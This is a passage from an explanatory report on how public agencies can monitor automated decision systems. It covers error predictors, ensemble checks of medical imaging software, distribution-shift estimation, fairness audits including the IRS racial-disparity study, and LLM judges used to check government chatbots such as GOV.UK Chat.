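Language models are harder to monitor in this way because they do many kinds of task and may fail at easy tasks even when they succeed at difficult ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested simple input-only predictors on 41 language models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style test. They turned each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each version, which made 492 pairs of a language model and a predictor.

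Most of the predictors performed close to chance, though a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions each pair of predictor and language model could accept while keeping the error rate among the accepted questions below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions, partly because the best language model was right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10%, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every pair. An agency that wanted a language model to answer callers unaided, with fewer than one wrong answer in twenty, would have had to send almost every call to a person.

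*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports much better results from a method called ADeLe. First, a language model rates each test item on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it demands. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

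To make the predictions, the researchers gave these 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, to a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 test items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or published tests. The average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar material, 0.81 on whole tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. In these three cases, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

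The most relevant figure for an agency is usually 0.75, because its own work will seldom resemble a published test. Even that may be too high for current systems. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before answering, and for models that do this, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower on new benchmarks than on familiar material. For other models, it was 0.01 to 0.06 lower.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The paper, however, reports AUROCs for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar material and 0.85 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

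The 15 models are also old, the newest having come out in January 2025. In its 2026 write-up, the ADeLe Team reports results for the same models and acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the rated test items to study AI systems' tendencies rather than their abilities. Nobody seems to have published a test of the predictor on the models that agencies would buy in late 2026.

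The test material probably explains part of the gap between ADeLe and PredictaBoard. For comparison, the ADeLe researchers trained a predictor on simple averages of numbers that represent the words in each item. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar material, while PredictaBoard's predictors, several of which used similar methods, mostly did little better than chance. ADeLe mixes 63 tasks of widely varying difficulty, so a predictor can do well by recognising the type of task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks in many steps. A high AUROC over a mix of tasks may show only that the predictor can tell which tasks are hard, which is little help in deciding which attempt at a given task to stop.

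The benefits agency could be misled in the same way. Suppose it receives 90,000 simple claims, of which 2% are decided wrongly, and 10,000 complicated ones, of which 32% are, for a total of 5,000 errors. A predictor that could only tell the two types apart would have a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.78, but would do no better than chance within either type. The agency could replace it with a rule that sends complicated claims to a caseworker. Reporting AUROC separately for each type would reveal the problem.

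### Comparing closed software with other models

Another way to find likely errors is to train several models to do the same job as the monitored system and see whether they agree with it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this at Stanford with commercial software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. US regulators had cleared the software for use, but hospitals can't inspect its internals. The researchers trained five models on 18,370 head scans and compared their answers with the software's on 2,919 others:

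| | Software was right | Software was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

If a hospital flagged every scan on which at least one model disagreed, it would catch 454 of the 592 errors, a recall of 77%. The software would be wrong on about 35% of the flagged scans, compared with 20% of all scans. But radiologists would have to look more closely at 45% of the scans, so Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds. If the software reported bleeding, they advised less trust when two or fewer of the five models agreed. If it reported no bleeding, they advised less trust only when none agreed.

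The value of these warnings depended on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had it, correcting the flagged errors among the software's reports of bleeding improved accuracy by 38% relative to the software alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Among its reports of no bleeding, which were already 98% accurate, the improvement was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. A hospital might reasonably switch off warnings about reports of no bleeding in its outpatient clinic.

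In 138 cases, all five models agreed with the software when it was wrong. These cases are a small percentage of scans, as Fang and colleagues note, but they make up 23% of the software's errors. Most of them were caused by very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. These are shared blind spots of the kind that Shark warned about.

The method needs no ground truth for new cases, but it takes a lot of labelled data to set up. Performance kept improving up to about 10,000 training scans, and the researchers suggest starting with four or five models. An agency that can build five working models of its own might not need to keep paying for the vendor's model.

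### Estimating how many decisions are wrong

The methods so far pick out individual decisions. A manager may also want to know whether the error rate is rising, before appeals or audits provide an answer. A well-calibrated predictor can provide an estimate, since its probabilities add up to the expected number of errors. Suppose that the benefits agency's predictor sorts claims into three groups:

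| Predicted chance of error | Claims in year 1 | Expected errors | Claims in year 2 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 60,000 | 600 |
| 12% | 15,000 | 1,800 | 30,000 | 3,600 |
| 48% | 5,000 | 2,400 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

No claim in the table has a predicted chance of being wrong above 50%, so if the agency counted only claims above that threshold, its estimate would be zero in both years. Elder and colleagues also got better estimates from averaging the probabilities than from counting this way. In year 2 the agency receives more difficult claims, and the estimate based on averaging rises to 9,000 without anyone checking new decisions. That estimate is right as long as each group has the same error rate as before.

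Elder and colleagues at IBM also trained a further model to estimate how far off the predicted accuracy might be. They tested it on fifteen public tabular data sets, including records of loans and credit-card defaults, which resemble the data that many agencies hold. To imitate change over time, they resampled the records, for example by removing 50% to 70% of them so that one kind of customer became more or less common. The right answer for each record never changed, so the tests covered only the kind of change in the table above.

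*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method of estimating the error rate that uses only the monitored system's confidence. The agency uses labelled claims to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of claims below it equals the known error rate. If 5% of decisions are wrong and 5% of claims have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. The share of new claims below 0.7 is then the estimated error rate for those claims. The claims below the threshold are not necessarily the wrong ones, because the method matches only the totals. In the paper's experiments, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

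It did much worse in later tests, where its estimates of accuracy were off by 17 to 18 percentage points on average. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports those tests and presents its own system, MetaEvaluator, which learns from a reference pool of other models. For each model in the pool, it measures how much the model's outputs on new data differ from those on its training data. A small neural network learns to predict the model's true accuracy on the new data from that difference. To assess a model from outside the pool, MetaEvaluator keeps the network fixed and adjusts a short list of numbers that describes the new model, which takes one or two minutes.

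MetaEvaluator's estimates were off by an average of 3.7 points for models that turn questions into database queries and 3.8 points for image classifiers. For language models where the researchers could see only the text outputs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average error was 4.7 points. The method needs labelled reference data to adjust to each new model, although Pham and colleagues call it label-free. Only the data on which the agency wants an estimate can be unlabelled.

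An accuracy estimate that is off by about four percentage points on average can still distinguish a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. For the benefits agency, however, the estimated number of errors would be off by an average of about 4,000 claims a year in either direction, too much to reliably distinguish a year with 5,000 errors from one with 9,000.

### Telling new data from old

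All these estimates assume something about how the data have changed, so it helps to know whether they have changed at all. The agency can check by training a classifier to tell old claims from new ones. It takes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of the claims and tests it on the other half. If the claims have not changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, the new claims look different, and the fields it relies on most may help explain why.

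The classifier needs no ground truth, because the agency already knows when each claim arrived. Someone has to remove fields that reveal the date, such as claim numbers, or the classifier will be right every time just by using those fields. Elder and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind to help estimate the uncertainty of their accuracy predictions, and found them more useful than any other source of information they tried.

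A detected shift is a reason to look closer, but it does not show that errors have risen. A new online form might change how claimants enter their addresses, which the classifier would detect at once even though the benefits model was unaffected. An influx of seasonal workers might change the claims only a little but cause thousands of errors.

### Why no method works under every shift

The opposite case is worse. Suppose the legislature lowers the limit on claimants' savings and the vendor does not update the benefits model. The same kinds of people apply and fill in the same forms, but 4,000 decisions that would have been right under the old rule are now wrong, so the number of errors rises from 5,000 to 9,000.

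The estimate stays at 5,000. Each claim looks the same as it would have last year, so the benefits model gives it the same score with the same confidence, and the error predictor gives it the same probability. The classifier that compares old and new claims is right half the time, which would normally be reassuring because it suggests that the claims haven't changed. Models trained on old decisions, like the five in the Stanford study, would agree with the benefits model as often as before.

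A better algorithm would not help. If two agencies have identical claims and models but only one has the new rule, a method that uses only old labelled claims and new unlabelled ones receives the same data from both, so it must return the same estimate for both. The correct number is 9,000 for the agency with the new rule and 5,000 for the other, so any single estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

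Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without assumptions about the monitored system, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and the assumptions about the shift are together consistent with only one relationship between cases and their correct answers. Every method that works therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, even if its designers never state it.

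An agency also can't tell how many decisions are wrong just by seeing that the claims have changed, because the same visible change can have different causes. Garg and colleagues show this with a mathematical example, and a simplified benefits model can illustrate it. Suppose the model approves every claim with a payslip and refuses every claim without one, and the share of claims without a payslip rises from 19% to 35.5%. The agency might assume that claims with and without a payslip are each as likely to qualify as they were last year. Or it might assume that more unqualified people are applying, and that qualified and unqualified claimants are each as likely to attach a payslip as before.

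| | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| This year, under the first assumption | about 2,400 | about 3,700 | about 6,100 |
| This year, under the second assumption | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |

Both assumptions fit the claims the agency can see, but they differ in how many errors they imply and whom those errors harm. Wrongful refusals nearly double under the first assumption and fall by a quarter under the second.

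The result applies to methods that use no new ground truth, so an agency can avoid the problem by collecting some. It will usually know when a rule has changed, and it can then have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims under the new rule. Deciding 500 claims would take about 170 hours, and the caseworkers would find about 25 errors if the error rate were still 5% and about 45 if it had risen to 9%. These counts would vary somewhat by chance, but they would help the agency distinguish the two cases, which it could not do with any amount of unlabelled data.

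### Errors among the claims that nobody reviews

Daily reviews of flagged claims give an agency ground truth only for claims that the predictor selected. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels: whether anyone learns the right answer for a case depends on an earlier decision about that case.

The benefits agency's predictor flagged 4,000 of the 5,000 errors in its test, but the agency knew the right answer to every claim in that test. In normal use, caseworkers would decide only the flagged claims, and they would find the 4,000 errors. The other 1,000 would go unnoticed, apart from a few that came to light on appeal. Those few would not be representative, because claimants who receive money by mistake have little reason to appeal.

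Retraining the predictor on these records makes the problem worse. If the agency treats every unreviewed decision as right, it trains the new predictor to give low probabilities to claims like the 1,000 that the old one missed. The agency will also measure a recall of 100%, because it knows only about errors that the predictor flagged. If it leaves out the unreviewed claims, the new predictor learns only from claims that an earlier version flagged. About 30% of those decisions are wrong, so the new predictor's probabilities may be far too high for ordinary claims, and it has no examples of the errors among them.

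Suppose the savings limit changes and all 4,000 new errors are among the unflagged claims, bringing the missed errors to 5,000. Caseworkers still find 4,000 errors a year in the flagged claims, and retraining on their findings does not help, however often the agency does it. Tax authorities face a similar problem. The IRS can learn from completed examinations, but if its models helped choose which returns to examine, the results reveal little about the returns that were not chosen.

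The remedy is to review some unflagged claims at random. If caseworkers decide 1% of the 86,500 unflagged claims, or 865, they can expect to find about 10 errors. Each of these stands for 100, so the estimate for all unflagged claims is 1,000. In general, the agency can estimate the total by dividing each error it finds by the probability that it would have reviewed that claim:

estimated errors = Σ (z / probability of review)

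The sum covers every reviewed claim. Flagged claims have a review probability of 1, so the 4,000 errors among them count once each, and the estimated total is 5,000 errors. The agency can use the same weights when it retrains the predictor, so that each sampled claim counts as much as the 100 it represents.

Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, let alone for comparing error rates between groups of claimants. But after the change in the savings limit, the same sample would contain about 50 errors, and the agency would have good reason to investigate. The extra reviews take about 290 hours a year, less than a fifth of one caseworker's time. When budgets are tight, they are easy to cut because they find no error in nearly 99% of the sampled claims.

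## Searching for groups that a system treats worse

A random sample can give the benefits agency a fair estimate of its total errors without showing which groups are most affected. Suppose that 2,000 of the year's 100,000 claims come from self-employed parents under 25, and the benefits model is wrong on 300 of those claims, or 15%. It makes 4,700 errors on the other 98,000 claims, a rate of 4.8%, so the overall error rate is still 5%.

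Agencies usually check whether a system treats some groups worse by comparing error rates across a short list of protected groups, such as women or disabled people. This can miss groups defined by a combination of traits. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. In an evenly mixed population, it approves half of all men, women, Black people and white people, but no Black women.

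Real systems show milder versions of this. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites a study of three commercial face-recognition systems that identified gender with roughly 90% accuracy. Their accuracy differed by as much as 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Ten yes-or-no traits, taken three at a time, define 960 groups. Researchers therefore train a meta-model to search for the ones that the system treats worse.

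### How a learned search works

Let f(x) be the benefits model's estimate of the probability that claimant x qualifies, and let y be 1 if the claimant really does qualify and 0 otherwise. The search has four steps:

1. Caseworkers decide a random sample of claims afresh, and the agency calculates f(x) − y for each one. A negative number means that the score was too low.
2. The agency trains an auditor model, such as a small decision tree, to predict these differences from the claimants' traits. The result is a rule h(x), which might be 1 for self-employed parents under 25 and 0 for everyone else.
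3. The agency applies the rule to labelled claims that the auditor model has not used, and checks whether the scores in that group are still too low or too high.
4. If they are, the agency records the group, corrects its scores in a copy of the results, and searches again with fresh claims.

Without the correction in the fourth step, the auditor model would probably find the same group every time. Kim and colleagues' version, Multiaccuracy Boost, replaces the original scores with the corrected ones. It needs only the monitored system's outputs and a fairly small labelled sample, so an agency can use it on a model it has no right to alter. It also searches separately among the cases the system approved and those it refused, because the two kinds of error may have different causes.

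Kim and colleagues tested the method on detecting gender from photographs, predicting incomes, and a partly artificial medical diagnosis task. Accuracy improved for minority groups even though the auditor model did not receive the trait that defined those groups. This works only if the data include other features that correlate with the trait.

### What passing the test establishes

The search stops when the scores meet a condition called multiaccuracy, at least as far as the auditor model can tell:

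|E[h(x) × (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every rule h in the chosen class

E means the average over all claims, and α is the tolerance. For a rule that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left side is the group's share of claims multiplied by the average amount by which its scores are too high or too low. If a group makes up 2% of claims and its scores are 10 percentage points too low, the left side is 0.002, so the group easily passes with a tolerance of 0.01. It would still just pass if its scores were 50 points too low.

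*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports a measure that divides each group's error by the group's share of cases and takes the largest result. This treats small groups more fairly, but the figure can be large by chance when a group has only a few labelled cases.

A model can also pass despite making many errors in a group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that the model outputs only yes or no, and that it wrongly refuses 10% of a group and wrongly approves another 10%. A fifth of the decisions are wrong, but the average difference is zero. Searching among approvals and refusals separately would reveal the problem, since all the errors in each set have the same sign.

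Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy limits a group's error rate if the class contains a rule that nearly matches the right answers in that group. The limit is 2(α + τ)/γ, where γ is the group's share of cases and τ is the rule's average distance from the right answers over all cases. For a group with 2% of claims, and with α and τ both at 0.001, the limit is 20%, which is a weak guarantee for an agency whose overall error rate is 5%.

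The search also depends on the accuracy of the ground truth, so it will miss a group that the caseworkers and the benefits model both wrongly refuse.

Multicalibration, proposed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2017, is a stricter condition. It requires that in every group, about 20% of the people with a score of 20% actually qualify, about 80% of those with a score of 80%, and so on. Suppose half the claimants in a group have a score of 20%, the other half have 80%, and half of each set qualify. The average score matches the share of claimants who qualify, so the scores pass the multiaccuracy test for this group. They fail the multicalibration test because claimants with a score of 80% are no more likely to qualify than those with a score of 20%.

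Companies have made little use of multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say this is because existing methods require people to list the groups by hand, do not scale to large systems, or make predictions worse by other measures. Their method, developed mostly at Meta, is meant to avoid these problems. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that standard methods check only a fixed list of groups and treat any group below the tolerance as satisfactory. Its alternative checks every group in the data and makes no prediction where it cannot satisfy them all.

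### Why a search can miss a group

Checking a few listed groups takes almost no computing time, but checking every group that a large class of rules can define can be extremely slow. Kearns and colleagues prove this for checking whether a system approves every group at the same rate and whether it has the same false-positive rate in every group. Both checks are computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a learner must find a rule that predicts a set of labels better than a coin toss whenever some rule in the class does so by a certain margin. The learner's rule may have a smaller margin.

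Suppose that a system approves half of all claims but only 30% of those from a group that makes up a fifth of claimants, so it must approve 55% of the others. Someone who guessed "refused" for the group and "approved" for everyone else would be right 58% of the time. Unequal treatment therefore makes decisions easier to predict from group membership. Conversely, if a rule predicts decisions better than chance, the claimants it marks as refused, or those it marks as approved, form a group with an unusual approval rate.

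Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes, such as combinations of yes-or-no traits. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can finish the audit in a practical amount of time on some data sets. More data would not solve this. Twenty traits define over a million combinations, but the sample needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of traits.

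The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups in records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes that mostly describe race. The task was to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. They penalised the classifier for each group treated unfairly that the search found, which produced a range of classifiers. The most accurate had an error rate of about 12%, and one with no measured unfairness had a rate of about 21%. Always predicting low crime would have given 30%. They measured both error and unfairness on the training records, so the experiment does not show how well the results would hold for new communities.

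The benefits agency can verify a positive result much more easily than a negative one. If the search flags a group, caseworkers can review more of that group's claims. If the search finds nothing, there may be no such group, or the auditor model may have missed it. The agency can test the auditor model by planting artificial errors in a known group and checking whether the search finds them, though success would not guarantee that it could find every other group.

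### Chance findings in a long search

Suppose that the agency has 5,000 labelled claims with an error rate of 5%, and the search reports a group of 100 claims with 15 errors. A typical group of that size would have five. If each claim in the group really had a 5% chance of error, the probability of 15 or more errors would be:

P(15 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), for k from 15 to 100, ≈ 0.00014

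That is about 1 in 7,400. If the agency had chosen this group before looking at the data, it would have strong evidence of a problem.

The evidence is weaker if the agency found the group by searching 1,000 candidates of the same size. Even if every group had a true error rate of 5%, the probability that at least one would show 15 or more errors is 1 − (1 − 0.000136)^1,000, or about 13%. This calculation assumes the groups are independent. Real groups overlap, which changes the probability, but it cannot exceed 13.6%. If the threshold were 10 errors instead of 15, false findings would be almost certain. Each group of 100 would have a 2.8% chance of reaching it, so about 28 of the 1,000 groups would do so by chance.

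The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of groups, giving 0.005%. A group would need 16 errors to pass this test, so the group with 15 would narrowly fail. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, uses a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the groups it flags. It also marks groups below a minimum size as too small to test and estimates how large a gap each comparison could detect, so that a hospital does not conclude there is no disparity when it has too little data to tell.

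The number of candidates in a learned search is rarely clear, because a decision tree rejects many possible rules while it is being built. Testing the finding on new claims is easier. The agency now knows which group to check, so caseworkers can draw 100 new claims from it and decide them in about 33 hours. If the agency treats ten or more errors as confirmation, a group with a true error rate of 5% has about a 3% chance of being wrongly confirmed, and a group with a true rate of 15% has about a 94% chance of being correctly confirmed. The new claims also give a better estimate of the group's error rate, because the search picked the group partly for its extreme first result.

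Researchers disagree about how widely to search. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) criticises methods that check only listed groups and need large samples, and favours a test that scans all the groups in the audit data in one pass. Kearns and colleagues warn that searching every possible group can turn up patterns that are only noise. If any set of people can count as a group, an auditor could accuse any imperfect system of mistreating the "group" of people it got wrong. They prefer to search only groups defined by a large but limited class of rules, which seems the safer choice for an agency with a few thousand labelled claims.

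The measure can also create false gaps between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of software that detects faked videos, reports that correcting a flaw in the standard measure of calibration cut every group's measured error by a factor of two to four. The data covered only 70 people, too few for the audit to detect gaps of the size that remained.

Choosing test cases more carefully may reduce the work such audits require. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies an auditor who chooses which queries to send to a model's owner. Its measure keeps the sign of each disparity, so the result shows which group is worse off.

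### Measuring a gap when race is not recorded

Many agencies, including the IRS, do not record race, so they cannot directly compare how their systems treat different racial groups. Asking people their race may not be enough. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, Stanford professor Daniel Ho said that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary.

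Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a team that included Ho and government economists, used a statistical model to predict race instead. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 781,000. For each return, they estimated the probability that the main filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The calculation multiplies odds:

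odds of being Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people and among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black and the ratios for one taxpayer are 2, 3 and 4. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are 12/88 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which the researchers say is probably untrue. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) also uses IRS records without race data, to study who claims the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

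Errors in predicted race can hide a real gap in audit rates. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 taxpayers a 50% probability of being Black, and 500 of them are. The tax agency audits 2% of the Black taxpayers but only 1% of the others. Weighting each person by the predicted probabilities gives an audit rate of 1.5% for both groups.

Elzayn and colleagues dealt with this by calculating two estimates. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audited a return, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b be the predicted probability of being Black. One estimate compares average audit rates, weighted by b and by 1 − b. The other is the slope of a straight line fitted to Y against b. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, then in a large sample:

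weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

slope estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The weighted estimate is too low if, among people with the same predicted probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The slope estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher predicted probability, perhaps because their names and neighbourhoods are associated with lower incomes. If both are true, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

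To test this, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both patterns held, and less complete data from six other states gave similar results. The range still depends on these patterns holding nationally. A method without such assumptions could not even establish which group the IRS audited more.

By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low to moderate incomes. The gap was about 2 to 3 points among claimants, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 points among other taxpayers.

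### Why the gap arose

The IRS selected most audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants automatically, without using race. It still audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting, so differences in how much tax people underreported did not explain the gap.

To look for the cause, the researchers avoided the problem of selective labels by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. On the returns in this set that claimed the EITC, they simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit:

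| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depended on the type of error the system was used to find. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% wrongly claimed a dependant, an error that was more common among Black claimants. Of the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% understated business income, and the people who understated it the most were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's main selection program was meant to find overclaimed credits. Prediction errors seem to have added to the gap, which was wider when the simulation used predicted overclaims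 than when it used true ones.

A search for prediction errors could miss most of this disparity. A model that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would pass any multiaccuracy test and still select Black claimants nearly twice as often as others. The agency has to decide what the model should predict, and changing that raises audit costs. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

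### What the tax agency did

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings suggested it might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. He said the IRS had used predicted race only to analyse past audits and would not use it to select taxpayers for audit. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, and had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

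GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) identified a problem with the ground truth the IRS used to judge its audit selection. The IRS measured success partly by how few audits led to no change in tax, but it counted an audit as having changed the tax if the taxpayer never answered its letters. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Because the agency used past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who do not answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which were still open in January 2025.

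Missing data also contributed. The IRS uses records linking parents to their children to check EITC claims, and the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that the agency lacked these records more often for Black parents. The subcommittee could not yet tell whether the agency's changes would close the gap.

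*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the Treasury inspector general for tax administration, found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots of machine-learning models for selecting returns, but it had no results yet and had set no goals for reducing racial disparity. It agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

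Fewer audits do not by themselves make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the 2014 audit rates for all EITC claimants, the estimated gap would shrink from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still face 2.9 times the rate of others. Staff losses could also reduce audits further without any improvement in the model that selects them. Accounting Today's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* reports that the unit that examines these credits lost 86 of its 439 examiners in fiscal 2025.

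## Using language models to test and grade other language models

The methods described so far need a recorded right answer to mark each decision against. Chatbots and drafting tools produce free text, which is harder to mark. Suppose the benefits agency adds a chatbot to its website, and a claimant asks whether she has to report that her partner has moved in. The chatbot replies that she does, but leaves out the 30-day deadline. She reports the change after two months and loses money. The answer contained no false statement, many differently worded answers would have been acceptable, and nothing in the agency's records connects her loss to the chatbot.

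Staff who read the answer would probably notice the missing deadline, but a heavily used chatbot produces more answers than staff can read. Agencies therefore use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs.

### How an automated test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. A language model writes test questions, often by rewording real queries.
2. The chatbot answers them.
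3. An LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must include and avoid.
4. People grade a sample of the same answers, which shows how often the judge is wrong.

For the question about the partner, the rubric might require the answer to link to the right form and to say that the claimant must report the change and by when. The judge can also split an answer into separate claims and compare each one with the official guidance. To choose between two versions of the chatbot, the agency can give the judge an answer from each and ask which is better.

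Model-written questions are easy to produce, but they can differ from what the public would write, as the unusually frank scenarios in the AI Act benchmark did. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *LionGuard 2*, when they built a filter for harmful text for Singapore's government. They used an OpenAI model to turn comments from local forums into chatbot queries, and such synthetic texts made up over half of their test set. Training the filter on machine translations into Malay and Tamil made it worse. After reading the translations, the researchers suspected that they had lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong. An agency that tested its chatbot with translations like these might conclude that it was safe in Tamil only because the questions had become milder.

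The simplest way to choose the answers that people grade in the fourth step is to take a random sample. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose a better sample. The judge and several other models first grade every answer. A program then draws 20 random samples and calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models in each. People grade the sample in which this agreement is closest to its level across all the answers. Compared with ordinary random selection, the method reduced the average error in estimates of the judge's reliability by 18.7% and the number of human grades needed by 32.5%.

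How much the method saves depends on whether the other models disagree with the judge in roughly the same places people would. If all the models overlook missing deadlines, their agreement doesn't help identify a sample that would reveal that fault. Unlike random sampling, the method doesn't guarantee that estimates will be right on average, but its typical error is smaller.

### Testing before launch and checking live answers

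Before launch, the agency knows the test questions and can write an ideal answer to each. Once the chatbot is public, the agency has no ideal answers to compare replies with and only seconds to check each one. A live check can still look for claims that the guidance does not support, or for personal advice the chatbot is not supposed to give. A false alarm by the judge before launch takes up a reviewer's time, while one in a live check can deprive someone of a good answer.

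The UK government uses both kinds of check on GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from published government guidance. It became available to users of the government's app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for the chatbot:

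- Its answers follow the guidance it retrieved.
- They address the question, and it handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- The facts are right.
- No necessary detail is missing.
- Its performance is consistent.
- It avoids inappropriate content that could damage the government's reputation.

*GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published by the UK's technology department (DSIT) in October 2025, describes how language models check the chatbot's replies before and after launch. For tests before launch, the team pairs questions with ideal answers, and a language model scores the chatbot's replies on qualities such as factual precision and recall. In live use, a language model reviews each reply for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user receives the reply only if it passes.

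The developers added this check in 2024, after testers who deliberately attacked the chatbot exposed problems that better instructions seemed unlikely to fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), a record of the decision, compares a separate model call for each rule with a single call for all of them. Separate calls would have been more transparent, but the team chose a single call because it was faster and cheaper. It also planned to watch the false-positive rate, because false alarms would make the chatbot less useful.

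### What the British results measure

Two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Experts and automated tools scored the answers together, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the failures were incomplete answers.

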